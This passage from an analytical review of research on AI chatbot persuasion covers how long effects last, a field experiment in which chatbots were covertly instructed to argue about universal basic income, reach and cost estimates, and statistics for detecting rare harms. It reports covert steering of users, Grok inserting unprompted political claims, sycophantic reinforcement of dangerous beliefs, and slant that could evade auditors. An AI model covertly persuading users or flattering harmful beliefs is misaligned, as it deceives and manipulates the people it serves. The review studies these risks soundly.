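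In the British experiments of 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned some participants again after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. The effect faded more slowly than in three of the four campaigns that Kalla and Broockman followed, where the early effects had disappeared by the later survey.

Lin and colleagues contacted their American participants again more than a month later. They checked whether people who had moved further straight after the conversation were also further from their starting point at the follow-up, and estimated from this that about a third of the original shift in preference had survived. With this method, a careless first answer followed by more considered ones would look like a lasting change, even if the chatbot had no effect. A direct comparison of the two randomly assigned groups, which avoids this problem,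 suggested that about a quarter of the effect on preference remained, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has the longest follow-up. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, 2,782 people rated the same issues again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and by then neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

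These figures suggest that persuasion fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If an effect shrank to 40% of its size each month, only 0.01% would be left after ten months, but about 15% of the AI effect remained at a follow-up that typically came after ten months. The comparison mixes different models and issues, so the shape of the decline is uncertain. The remaining effect does make it hard to dismiss the original shifts as politeness towards the researchers, since participants would have little reason to keep up a polite answer for that long.

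When a persuasive effect fades, it does not reverse what people have already done, such as the donations participants made to Save the Children. For a harm that depends on a single decision, the size of the effect in the first few hours could matter more than how much is left after a month.

### What the experiments hold fixed

All of these results come from conversations that researchers arranged, and several features of the arrangement affect how far the numbers apply elsewhere.

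Participants had agreed to take part and were paid for their time, so the data include few people who would close the window after one political message. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves doubt that many people will choose to sustain demanding political discussions with an AI, and the much smaller effect in Velez and colleagues' field experiment supports that doubt. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, add that voters outside an experiment hear competing messages and can ignore any source they like.

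People's expectations also matter. Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), which may have put some of them on guard. But in the petition experiments, the models had instructions not to reveal their purpose. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested conversations about economic misconceptions and found that a model persuades less well when people think it is politically biased. So a chatbot might do worse than these averages if it has a partisan reputation, or better if people trust it.

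The experiments mostly measure the effect of one conversation on one topic. Some participants returned for further sessions, but usually to discuss a different topic. Nobody in these studies spent months talking to the same chatbot about the same worry, so the experiments can't show whether further conversations would add to the effect of the first or change little.

Researchers also chose most of the topics, partly because they were suitable for testing. For their first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues picked issues with moderate public support so that opinions could move in either direction. This is sensible for comparing models, but it makes the average weak evidence of how AI conversations affect beliefs that people hold with complete certainty, or views on personal matters such as a diagnosis or a failing marriage.

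The participants were adults from the general population, recruited largely through online survey panels. In the British studies, they also had to pass a writing test or similar check before their answers counted. Such samples include no children and few people in an acute psychiatric crisis. Hackenburg and colleagues weighted their results by age, sex and education, which makes a sample resemble the country in those respects but cannot add people who never signed up.

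Researchers deliberately measure mild outcomes. It would be unethical to have a chatbot argue people out of taking their medicine to see how many stopped, so they ask people about policies and candidates, or invite them to sign petitions or make small donations. We can't infer from a 10-point shift on housing policy how far the same model would move someone deciding whether to call a doctor.

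## How much AI persuasion reaches people in ordinary use?

In the survey experiments, researchers arranged every conversation and chose its subject. Velez and colleagues instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes, where it could argue only when a suitable moment came up. They worried that a company could quietly change its chatbot's instructions and steer millions of users. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The field experiment tested a much subtler form of steering.

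### Eight weeks of covert argument

The researchers built their own chatbot service, which ran on two commercial models and offered web search and voice. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For the first four weeks, participants used an assistant with no instruction about the issue under study, so that they would get to know and trust it. In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of the active users into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to persuade them, and 1,106 used one without that instruction. The other 632 also used a chatbot without the instruction, then had one openly persuasive conversation in the final survey.

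The subject was universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, and it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money or automation. The chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the participant's position in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where the point fitted. Participants earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations.

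The table compares both kinds of persuasion with no persuasion. The last two rows treat a question about a $1,500 monthly payment as if it were a ballot proposal.

| Movement towards the chatbot's side | Covert argument for eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in votes, percentage points | 1 | 21 |
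| 95% confidence interval for votes | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The seven weekly surveys taken along the way found no detectable effect, and no sign that one was building up.

In a separate survey experiment, a single open conversation with the same two models moved opinions about UBI by 0.56 and 0.82 SD, so weak models do not explain the result. A covertly instructed chatbot can also persuade people who are already discussing the subject, so secrecy does not explain it either. In a pilot, researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot covertly instructed to defend social media's effects on mental health. Compared with a chatbot told to give both sides, it moved opinions by 0.17 SD. About 0.10 SD remained after three weeks, and after nine weeks the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

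### Reach and strength

The covert chatbot mentioned UBI in only about 3.4% of conversations. Over the eight weeks, 60% of its users saw at least one mention. Only a third had seen one after five weeks, so the researchers gave participants in every group an economics news story and a set of suggested questions about money and the economy. They estimate that reaching 60% without these additions would have taken another 11 weeks.

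Some mentions hedged instead of arguing for the assigned side. Among people who completed the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who met at least one real argument by 51 percentage points. Velez and colleagues used this share to estimate the effect on the people whom the argument reached:

effect on people reached = effect on the whole group ÷ share reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD.

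With unrounded figures, the answer is 0.068 SD, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.136. The 0.034 is an average over everyone in the group, about half of whom never encountered an argument. If their views did not change, the others' views must have changed by about twice the average. The calculation assumes that the instruction could affect people only through a real argument. If the hedged mentions also persuaded anyone, 0.068 is too high.

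This estimate shows that scarce openings only partly explain the small average effect. Had the covert arguments been as persuasive as the open conversation, reaching only 51% of people would have roughly halved the average effect, from 0.36 SD to about 0.18 SD. The actual effect was a fifth of that because each covert argument was less persuasive.

The covert conversations had a weaker effect partly because they said less about UBI. The sentences that named it came to a median of 54 words, against 212 in the open conversation. Timing also contributed, because the survey measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a covert argument might have come weeks earlier. Velez and colleagues looked separately at the 24% of respondents whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI within 24 hours of the survey. In this group the average effect was 0.099 SD, and the estimated effect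 on people reached was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. When they widened the window to seven days, the two figures fell to 0.059 and 0.087 SD.

We would expect that pattern if covert persuasion fades within days. A company trying to swing an election would then have to reach voters shortly before they voted. But these people differed from the rest in what they chose to talk about, so recency may not be the cause. The chatbot also usually did not use the openings it had.

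More exposure did not produce a detectably larger effect. The researchers used conversations from before the treatment to predict which users would give the chatbot the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, yet the top third moved no further. This is only weak evidence that the effects of repeated conversations don't add up. The average user of the covert chatbot had about 1.2 persuasive conversations and moved 0.034 SD, or roughly 0.03 SD per conversation. At that rate, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD further than the bottom third, a difference the study was too imprecise to detect.

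### Who moved, and who noticed

Velez and colleagues had planned comparisons across 17 subgroups. The effect was larger among people who had used the service most before the treatment and among those who had reported moderate use of AI before the study. People who trusted the service moved 0.060 SD, compared with 0.021 SD for those who didn't, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Most of the other differences were just as uncertain. Because the average effect was so close to zero, the study could have found a susceptible subgroup only if its members had moved a great deal.

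Opponents of UBI moved by 0.057 SD, compared with 0.022 for supporters. This is probably just because the chatbot had more opportunities to persuade opponents, since arguments for UBI were easier to fit into a conversation than arguments against it. UBI came up in an average of 3.0 conversations for people assigned the favourable arguments and 1.8 for people assigned the unfavourable ones. In the open conversation, supporters moved more than opponents.

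On five-point scales, people with the covert chatbot also rated it 0.13 points higher than the control group did for trying to persuade them, and 0.12 points higher for bias. Their willingness to recommend it and their willingness to keep using it were each 0.113 SD lower, a difference more than three times as large as the shift in their opinions about UBI.

It is less certain whether this would deter a company. Participants with the covert chatbot trusted the service about as much as the others did and did not send detectably fewer messages. But they were paid for their conversations, so the study cannot show how many unpaid users would have left. Open persuasion would be much more conspicuous. When participants rated how much the chatbot was trying to persuade them, the open conversation scored 1.55 SD higher than a control conversation about autumn.

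### The case for a low risk

The case depends mainly on the first step in Zaller's account, which is whether a message reaches someone at all. Simon argues that getting a person's attention is harder than persuading them once they are paying attention. Tadepalli adds that people who volunteer for long conversations with an AI may not hold their beliefs very strongly.

The 2026 American midterm elections offer some support. A few campaigns used chatbots to canvass voters by text message, and one of them reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. Of those, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, texting 100,000 voters would produce 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 conversations lasting at least an hour.

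Tadepalli's other evidence is less direct. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending, but polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence about conversations with AI, because polls go wrong for many reasons and the money went to advertisements. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT, in which none of the five operations gained a real audience. The report covers only operations that OpenAI caught, and a more skilful one might have escaped notice. Still, if AI were swinging many votes, someone would probably have found clearer signs of it by now. Linch likewise gives the apparent lack of real-world effects more weight than the experiments, with moderate uncertainty.

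People also rarely talk to chatbots about politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and in 0.01% the user asked whom or what to vote for. On Velez and colleagues' service, 0.04% of conversations were about abortion and 0.3% about immigration, so a chatbot trying to change minds on those subjects would have had fewer chances than it had with UBI. The people who do raise politics are probably the most engaged, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

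The last part of the case is that covert persuasion leaves evidence, because a chatbot can persuade people only through what it writes. Outsiders can ask it the same questions repeatedly and look for changes in its answers. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to make its chatbot raise political subjects more often or argue harder, and either would make discovery more likely.

### What a persuaded voter costs

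*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* combines reach and persuasion in one figure, the cost of each additional voter persuaded:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of those reached who change their minds.

The effects come from a survey experiment with 5,198 people on whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Talking with a chatbot and watching a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points at first. A month later, each effect was about 5 points, which is the figure used in the calculation.

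Real viewers pay less attention to an advertisement than study participants do, so the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would remain outside the survey. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. To be cautious, the researchers used the lowest, which reduces the video's effect to 0.05 points. They left the chatbot's effect at 5 points and ran small trials to see what it costs to get someone into a conversation.

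| How the campaign reaches people | Cost per person | Assumed effect, percentage points | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| The same, with $1 for taking part | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

Running the model cost about five cents per conversation. Nearly all of the $3.68 went to getting people's attention, so cheaper AI would hardly change the result.

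The chatbot's advantage depends on treating the two methods differently. If the advertisement keeps 14% of its effect, as the median expert expected, its effect is 0.7 points and it costs about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, it would cost between about $340 and $530 per persuaded voter. The researchers acknowledge they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, because people recruited through the survey panel engaged with it more than those recruited through Meta.

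Chatbots were also hard to use on a large scale. Of 8,253 people who saw the ad offering $1, only 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes, or less than one for every 2,000 people.

These figures are for a campaign that has to buy attention. A company that owns a popular chatbot already has its users' attention, but it would lose goodwill and risk legal trouble and exposure if it used that attention to persuade them. The study dates from 2025, and newer models are more persuasive than the ones it tested.

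### How many voters ask chatbots about elections

A topic that comes up in a small share of conversations can still reach a large share of people. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the 3.4% of conversations that mentioned universal basic income reached 60% of participants, because each person had about 65 conversations over eight weeks. At the same rate of use, the 0.51% of Claude conversations about elections or voting would amount to one such conversation for every three people.

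Surveys count people directly, but their results depend on the question asked. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of American adults, or roughly 21 million people, were using chatbots for 2026 election information. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) cites another survey that puts election use at 40%.

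Political use also rises sharply around elections. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that politics was the main subject of about half a percent of American conversations in April and May 2026, and that holding a primary election raised a state's share by about 20%. On Election Day in November, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, which was about ten times the share in late September. If persuasion fades within days, conversations this close to the vote would have the most effect on it.

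Most of these people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But Anthropic found that they were much more likely to ask for help choosing in obscure contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. This weakens the argument that people who discuss politics with chatbots have already made up their minds, because someone who asks a chatbot how to vote on an unfamiliar proposal has no settled opinion. Kalla and Broockman also found campaigns more persuasive on ballot measures than in general elections.

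In Lin and colleagues' Canadian experiment, each chatbot accounted for about 4 points of the difference in voting intentions. If a company used an equally persuasive chatbot to steer all of the 8% who use chatbots for election information, it would change about 3 votes in every thousand. This rough estimate is generous, because it assumes that one company runs every chatbot, that the effect lasts until people vote and that nobody notices. Even a shift of that size would change the result only in a close race.

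Chatbots' current answers to voters look far milder. Just before the midterms, the Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask the same political questions from their own accounts, with memory of past conversations on and then off. With memory on, the answers leaned slightly further towards the user's own party, by 0.10 SD. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both times with memory on. The study did not measure whether anyone's opinion changed, but answers that lean towards a user's own side seem more likely to reinforce a view than to overturn it. The result also complicates the argument about detection, because auditors who query a model without a real user's history would miss any slant that depends on that history.

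Some voters see AI text without starting a conversation. The same project cites a survey in which 65% of Americans said they see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. AP-NORC (2026) found that daily use of AI search results rose from 7% to 15% of adults between 2024 and 2026, while daily use of chatbots rose from 6% to 11%. In the British experiments, reading a short AI-written message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, but those messages argued for one side, which a search summary normally doesn't do.

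### How far the field experiment generalises

Velez and colleagues studied one mild issue and expect smaller effects on issues that divide the parties. Their payments and suggested questions probably created more openings for persuasion than ordinary use would. The mild issue and this setup should both have made covert persuasion easier, which strengthens the case for a low risk.

Other choices in the study's design may have made persuasion harder. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction restrained and did not train the models to be persuasive, as a determined company might. Participants knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive material, which could have put them on guard. Eight weeks is also short compared with the years someone may use the same assistant. A company could steer its users on many subjects at once instead of one, although this would give auditors more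 chances to catch it.

We can also learn little about very heavy use from the experiment. A few people may account for much of the exposure to any kind of content, as Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*. They reviewed earlier research and found that most people see little false or inflammatory material online, while a small fringe who look for it see a great deal. They conclude that public debate exaggerates the typical person's exposure, and that platforms should be held accountable for what happens in the fringe, where the risk of harm is greatest.

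The same could be true of chatbots. Suppose 10,000 users have a million conversations, of which 5,000 are about politics. If those are spread evenly, there is one political conversation for every two users. But if 100 enthusiasts have 4,000 of them, each enthusiast has 40, and the other 9,900 users have about one for every ten people. Anthropic's percentages would be the same in both cases. Velez and colleagues paid participants for having ten conversations a week but nothing for more, which probably made their use more even.

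Nobody knows how 40 persuasive conversations would affect someone, and we can't learn this from an experiment in which people had about one on average. People who seek out a subject that often may already agree with what they find, as the audience for misinformation often does. If so, heavy exposure would change few of their minds, though it could still make them more certain or more willing to act.

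### Conversations that users start

The exposure argument is about persuaders who have to find an audience. It does not apply to people who bring a personal crisis to a chatbot, because they have raised the subject themselves and are already giving the chatbot their attention, perhaps for hours. A chatbot can also reinforce a dangerous belief by being too agreeable, without anyone giving it a hidden instruction that users or auditors might discover.

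Advice is also a much more common use of chatbots than politics. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports OpenAI data showing that practical advice is the largest category, at 28.1% of requests. Most of these requests presumably don't involve a crisis, but even a very small share can be a large number on a popular service. If crises were as rare as requests for voting advice are on Claude (one conversation in 10,000), a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 10,000 involving a crisis.

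Many of those conversations may do good, partly because they are easy to access. Velez and colleagues' experiment provides almost no evidence either way, because it included safeguards for participants in distress. A monitoring system alerted the researchers to unsafe exchanges, and in the social media pilot the chatbot had a hidden instruction to stop arguing if a user showed any sign of a crisis.

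## What can an experiment reveal about individual effects and rare harms?

Even without those safeguards, experiments on AI persuasion would have two further limits. They cannot show how a conversation affected a particular person, however many people take part. And if a harm is rare enough, an experiment of ordinary size will probably not include a single case.

An individual effect is the difference between a person's opinion after a conversation and the opinion the same person would have had without it. A larger sample makes each group's average more precise, but researchers still observe only one of these opinions for each participant. They can get closer with a crossover study, which gives the same person both treatments at different times. This works for a drug that leaves the body within days, but less well for persuasion, because people can't choose to forget an argument and the first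 conversation may affect the second answer.

Besides each group's average answer, an experiment shows how much the answers vary within the group and how the averages differ between kinds of people.

### What the spread of answers shows

If a conversation moved everyone by the same amount, the treatment group's answers would shift along the scale but would be just as spread out as the control group's. A difference in spread is therefore a sign of varying effects. Write Y0 for a person's opinion without the conversation and Y1 for their opinion with it. Since Y1 is Y0 plus the individual effect,

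Var(Y1) = Var(Y0) + Var(effect) + 2Cov(Y0, effect).

Var is the variance, or the SD squared. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if people with higher values of Y0 tend to have larger effects and negative if they tend to have smaller ones. If the effect is the same for everyone, the last two terms are zero and the two groups have the same spread. So unequal spread in a well-run randomised trial rules out a uniform effect, as Post and van den Heuvel (2022) explain in *On the distribution of individual causal effects of binary exposures*. The trial estimates Var(Y1) and Var(Y0), but it can't separate the other two terms, because calculating either one requires both Y0 and Y1 for the same person.

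Equal spread does not prove equal effects, because the last two terms can cancel. This could happen in group B from the earlier example, in which 200 of 10,000 people move 50 points and the others do not move. The variance of the effect is 49. Nobody above the midpoint of a 100-point scale can move up 50 points, so all 200 must come from the lower half. Suppose that without the conversation the whole group would have averaged 50, with an SD of 25, and these 200 people would have averaged 25.5. The covariance is then −24.5, and

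Var(Y1) = 625 + 49 − 49 = 625.

The conversation has left the spread exactly as it was, just as it would in group A, where everyone moves one point.

In *Assumption-Lean Differential Variance Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection*, Boileau, Zaki and colleagues (2025) expect such cancellations to be uncommon. But a near-cancellation is enough to hide varying effects in a real sample. Opinion scales also make a negative covariance likely, because people who already agree with the chatbot have little room to move further towards it.

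Medical researchers have used equal spread as evidence that a treatment with a small average effect does not have large effects on some individuals. Antidepressants improve scores on a standard depression scale by only about 2 points more than a placebo does. *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression* (Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller, 2020) looked for signs that some patients benefit much more. Across 169 trials with 58,687 patients, the spread of scores was almost the same with the drug as with the placebo. *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?* argues that the simplest interpretation of equal spread is that the treatment has the same effect on everyone.

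That is a reasonable argument against large effects in a large share of patients, because such effects would usually change the spread noticeably. It is a much weaker argument against extreme effects in a few people. Even if group B's covariance were zero, its SD would rise only from 25 to 26.

When the spread of outcomes does differ between the two groups, the amount of variation in individual effects remains uncertain. *Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects Using Analysis and Meta-analysis* (Mills, Higgins and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed a trial of online therapy for depression that followed 210 people for four months. Depression scores had an SD of 11.2 points in the therapy group and 13.5 in the control group, although chance could just about explain the difference. If the difference is real, therapy must have tended to lower scores more among people who would otherwise have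 had higher ones, which means the covariance is negative. *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* (2016) credits this inference to Raudenbush and Bloom. But the SD of the individual effects could still be anything from 2.3 points, the difference between the two SDs, to 24.7 points, their sum. The average improvement was 7.5 points, so the therapy could have helped nearly everyone if the SD was at the low end of that range, or made many people worse if it was at the high end.

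Researchers can narrow such a range only by assuming how the effect relates to Y0, and the trial cannot test that assumption. *Understanding variability* describes a case in which a different assumption reversed the result. McCutcheon and colleagues first assumed that drug and placebo effects were positively correlated, and reported that responses varied less among patients taking antipsychotics than among those taking a placebo. They later found evidence that the correlation was negative, and their reanalysis of the same 17,202 patients reported that responses varied more among those taking antipsychotics.

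A difference in spread can also come from uneven dropout or from the way a scale measures change. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* therefore recommends using such a difference to screen for varying effects, not to prove them.

### How many people could have been harmed?

For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone stops taking a prescribed medicine, an experiment can put limits on the number of people harmed. Let p0 be the share who would stop without the chatbot and p1 the share who would stop with it. *Individual Treatment Effect* (Zhang and Richardson, 2025) sorts everyone into four types: those who stop only with the chatbot (harmed), those who stop only without it (helped), those who stop either way, and those who continue either way.

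The harmed are all among those who stop with the chatbot, so their share cannot exceed p1. They are also all among those who would have continued without it, so their share cannot exceed 1 − p0. And the share harmed minus the share helped equals p1 − p0, so the share harmed must be at least that large. Together,

max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0).

Suppose 1% of people stop without the chatbot and 1.5% stop with it. The share harmed is then between 0.5% and 1.5%. The table shows the two extremes for 10,000 people.

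| | Fewest harmed | Most harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop only with the chatbot (harmed) | 50 | 150 |
| Stop only without it (helped) | 0 | 100 |
| Stop either way | 100 | 0 |
| Stop in neither case | 9,850 | 9,750 |

If 1% of people stop taking their medicine in both groups, the average effect is zero, but the share harmed could be between 0% and 1%. At the upper end, the chatbot leads 100 of every 10,000 users to stop and keeps a different 100 on their medicine. A chatbot could plausibly do both, since it might calm one user's panic about side effects and encourage another's suspicion of doctors.

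These limits apply to the true rates. A real experiment only estimates p0 and p1, which adds sampling error.

How informative the limits are depends on how common the outcome is. In the earlier example of a drug that raises survival from 30% to 55%, the drug could have killed anywhere from none to 300 of every 1,000 patients. Zhang and Richardson show that if both groups' rates lie between 5% and 95%, even unlimited trial data cannot rule out any of help, harm or no effect for a given individual at the 95% level. When the outcome is rare, a trial can establish that most people are unaffected. For example, if the rates are 1% and 1.5%, at least 97.5% of people would have the same outcome with or without the treatment.

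This supports the view that most users are safe, but the rest can still be a large number of people. In the earlier illustration, a chatbot with ten million users raised the yearly rate of first psychotic episodes from 3 to 4 in 10,000. That is a net increase of 1,000 episodes, but the chatbot could have caused between 1,000 and 4,000, because it may also have prevented up to 3,000 in other people.

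*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows how to tighten the limits by using traits recorded before the experiment. Researchers calculate the limits separately for each kind of person and then add them up. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 people would stop their medicine with the chatbot and 100 would stop without it, but the chatbot's effect depends on whether a person has had a psychotic episode before.

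| | People | Stop without the chatbot | Stop with the chatbot | Number harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous episode | 1,000 | 40 | 70 | 30 to 70 |
| No previous episode | 9,000 | 60 | 30 | 0 to 30 |
| Everyone, adding the two groups | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 30 to 100 |

We know from the information about previous episodes that the chatbot harmed at least 30 people, even though its average effect is zero. Without that information, we could not have ruled out that it harmed no one.

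Kallus applied the method to a French experiment that offered unemployed people standard benefits, counselling from a public agency or counselling from a private one, and recorded who found work within six months. Switching from private to public counselling had a slightly positive effect on average, so it would have looked harmless from the average alone. Once Kallus took the participants' recorded traits into account, the minimum share harmed by the switch was above zero. This means some people would have found work with private counselling but not with public counselling, although nobody can say exactly who they were.

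### Finding the people who are affected

In a subgroup analysis, researchers compare the average effect between groups of people, such as heavy and light users of chatbots. Statisticians call the difference between two groups' average effects an interaction. If a chatbot moves heavy users by an average of 3 points and light users by 1, the interaction is 2 points.

Interactions are much harder to detect than average effects. Suppose 1,000 people take part, half of them heavy users, and half of each group have the persuasive conversation. The estimate of the average effect compares 500 people with 500, while the estimate for heavy users compares 250 with 250, which makes its margin of error √2 times as large. The interaction is the difference between the effect on heavy users and the effect on the other participants. Because both effects are uncertain, subtracting one from the other multiplies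 the margin of error by √2 again, making it twice that of the average effect.

If the interaction is also half as large as the average effect, it is four times as hard to distinguish from chance. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the study needs 4² = 16 times as many people. Andrew Gelman raised the problem in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) and explained the reasoning in a 2023 post with the same title. Detecting an interaction as large as the average effect still requires about four times the sample, according to Mills and colleagues, and more if one group is much smaller than the other.

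Velez and colleagues only just detected an average effect of 0.034 SD with 2,566 people in their final survey. By Gelman's rule, they would have needed about 41,000 people to detect an interaction half that size (0.017 SD) equally well.

Small studies can also mislead when they find a difference between groups. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only about an 11% chance of detecting a difference in effect between groups that is half that size. To reach statistical significance, its estimate of that difference would have to be at least 2.8 times the true value. So when a study reports that one group is strikingly susceptible, the true difference may be much smaller, or there may be none.

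Testing many traits makes false discoveries likely. If a study makes 17 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or 58%. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the comparisons in advance and repeating any surprising result with new participants. They can also apply a stricter standard to each comparison, but this makes real differences harder to find.

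Very large effects are easier to detect. Suppose the 2% of people who move 50 points in group B all share a trait, such as a recent manic episode, and researchers record it beforehand. An experiment with 3,160 participants would include about 63 such people. With an SD of 25 points, the standard error of the effect among them would be about 6 points, so an effect of 50 would be easy to detect. The researchers would miss it if they didn't know which trait to ask about.

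Causal forests automate the search for groups that respond differently. A computer program builds a decision tree by repeatedly dividing participants according to their recorded traits. It chooses the divisions that make the effects in the resulting groups differ most. For example, it might first separate people over 60 from everyone else, then divide the older group by how much they trust AI. Within each final group, the program compares treated and untreated people. It builds hundreds or thousands of trees on random parts of the data and combines their results. Usually it chooses the divisions with one half of the data and estimates the effects with the other half, because if it used the same data for both, a chance pattern that led to a division would also exaggerate the estimated effect.

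For each person, the forest estimates the average effect among people with similar recorded traits. This average can differ from the person's own effect, though Post and van den Heuvel note that writing on machine learning sometimes treats the two as equivalent. For example, a forest may estimate an effect of 2 points for every 30-year-old woman who trusts AI, even if the effect is zero for most of them and large for a few.

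A forest also cannot use a trait that nobody recorded. Boileau and colleagues give an example from trials of cooling patients after a cardiac arrest. The effect may depend on how long the brain went without oxygen, but the trials did not directly record when advanced life support began, so researchers had to work it out from ambulance and hospital notes. Adding every trait that might matter is risky, because searches through many traits miss real differences and report false ones more often. In a persuasion experiment, whether someone has slept that week may matter more than their age or party, but few surveys include a question about sleep.

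### When an experiment finds no cases

Suppose researchers follow n people and none of them suffers a particular harm. If each person's risk is π, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − π)ⁿ. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is the risk at which that chance falls to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact solution, which is very close to 3 ÷ n in all but small samples:

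π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table shows what the rule would give for the persuasion experiments if researchers had looked for a severe harm and found no cases.

| Group with no cases | People | Upper limit on the risk | Possible cases among ten million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of the covert chatbot | 1,422 | 1 in 470 | 21,000 |
| Everyone in the field experiment | 3,160 | 1 in 1,050 | 9,500 |
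| Different people in the three British experiments | 42,357 | 1 in 14,100 | 710 |
| Total participants in those experiments | 76,977 | 1 in 25,700 | 390 |

These limits are hypothetical because the persuasion trials by Velez and colleagues and by Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure severe harms, such as hospital admissions or suicide attempts.

Even as a thought experiment, the last row overstates n because it counts repeat participants and the control groups. The rule requires n different people who were all exposed.

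*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, in how many people and for how long. If their methods would detect only half of cases, the upper limit doubles to 6 ÷ n. A survey taken right after a nine-minute conversation could not detect a harm that took three weeks to develop.

Treating the upper limit as an estimate would be equally wrong. A study with no cases among 3,160 people is compatible with a risk of 1 in 1,050, but also with no risk. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, regulators use the rule of three to set the official frequency of some side effects that never appeared in trials. This can make those side effects look more common than they are.

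For some harms, finding no cases would provide almost no information. If 3 people in 10,000 have a first psychotic episode each year, we would expect about 0.15 cases among 3,160 people in eight weeks. If chatbots doubled the rate, we would expect 0.3. An experiment of this size would most likely find no cases either way.

### How many people it takes to detect an increase

To show that a chatbot causes a harm that also occurs without it, researchers have to compare the rates in two groups. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

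n = 7.85 × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] ÷ (p1 − p0)².

If the risk doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the term in square brackets is about 0.0003 and the difference is 0.0001, so n is about 235,000 per group. The experiment would therefore need about 470,000 people to compare roughly 24 cases of the harm in the control group with 47 in the treatment group.

That is about 150 times the size of Velez and colleagues' experiment. They invited 4.97 million voters to enrol 4,423. At the same rate, the larger experiment would need more than 500 million invitations, about twice the number of adults in the United States. Detecting a smaller increase in risk, such as from 1 to 1.1 in 10,000, would take more than 16 million people in each group.

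Researchers could combine many experiments, but only if each recorded the same harm in a comparable way. They could also measure a more common warning sign, such as sleeping less or telling a chatbot things that suggest a delusion. If the sign occurred in 1% of people and the chatbot doubled that to 2%, about 2,300 people in each group would be enough to detect the increase. But a change in the warning sign might not lead to a change in the harm. In the petition experiments, the chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not reliably gain the most signatures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also cautions that general measures of well-being cannot replace a detailed check for harm.

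### Who is missing from the experiment

Even a large sample can reveal a rare harm only if it includes the people at risk. Suppose 1% of users are vulnerable, 2% of those users come to serious harm, and nobody else does. The overall risk is then 2 in 10,000, but an experiment that leaves out the vulnerable users will find no cases, however many participants it has.

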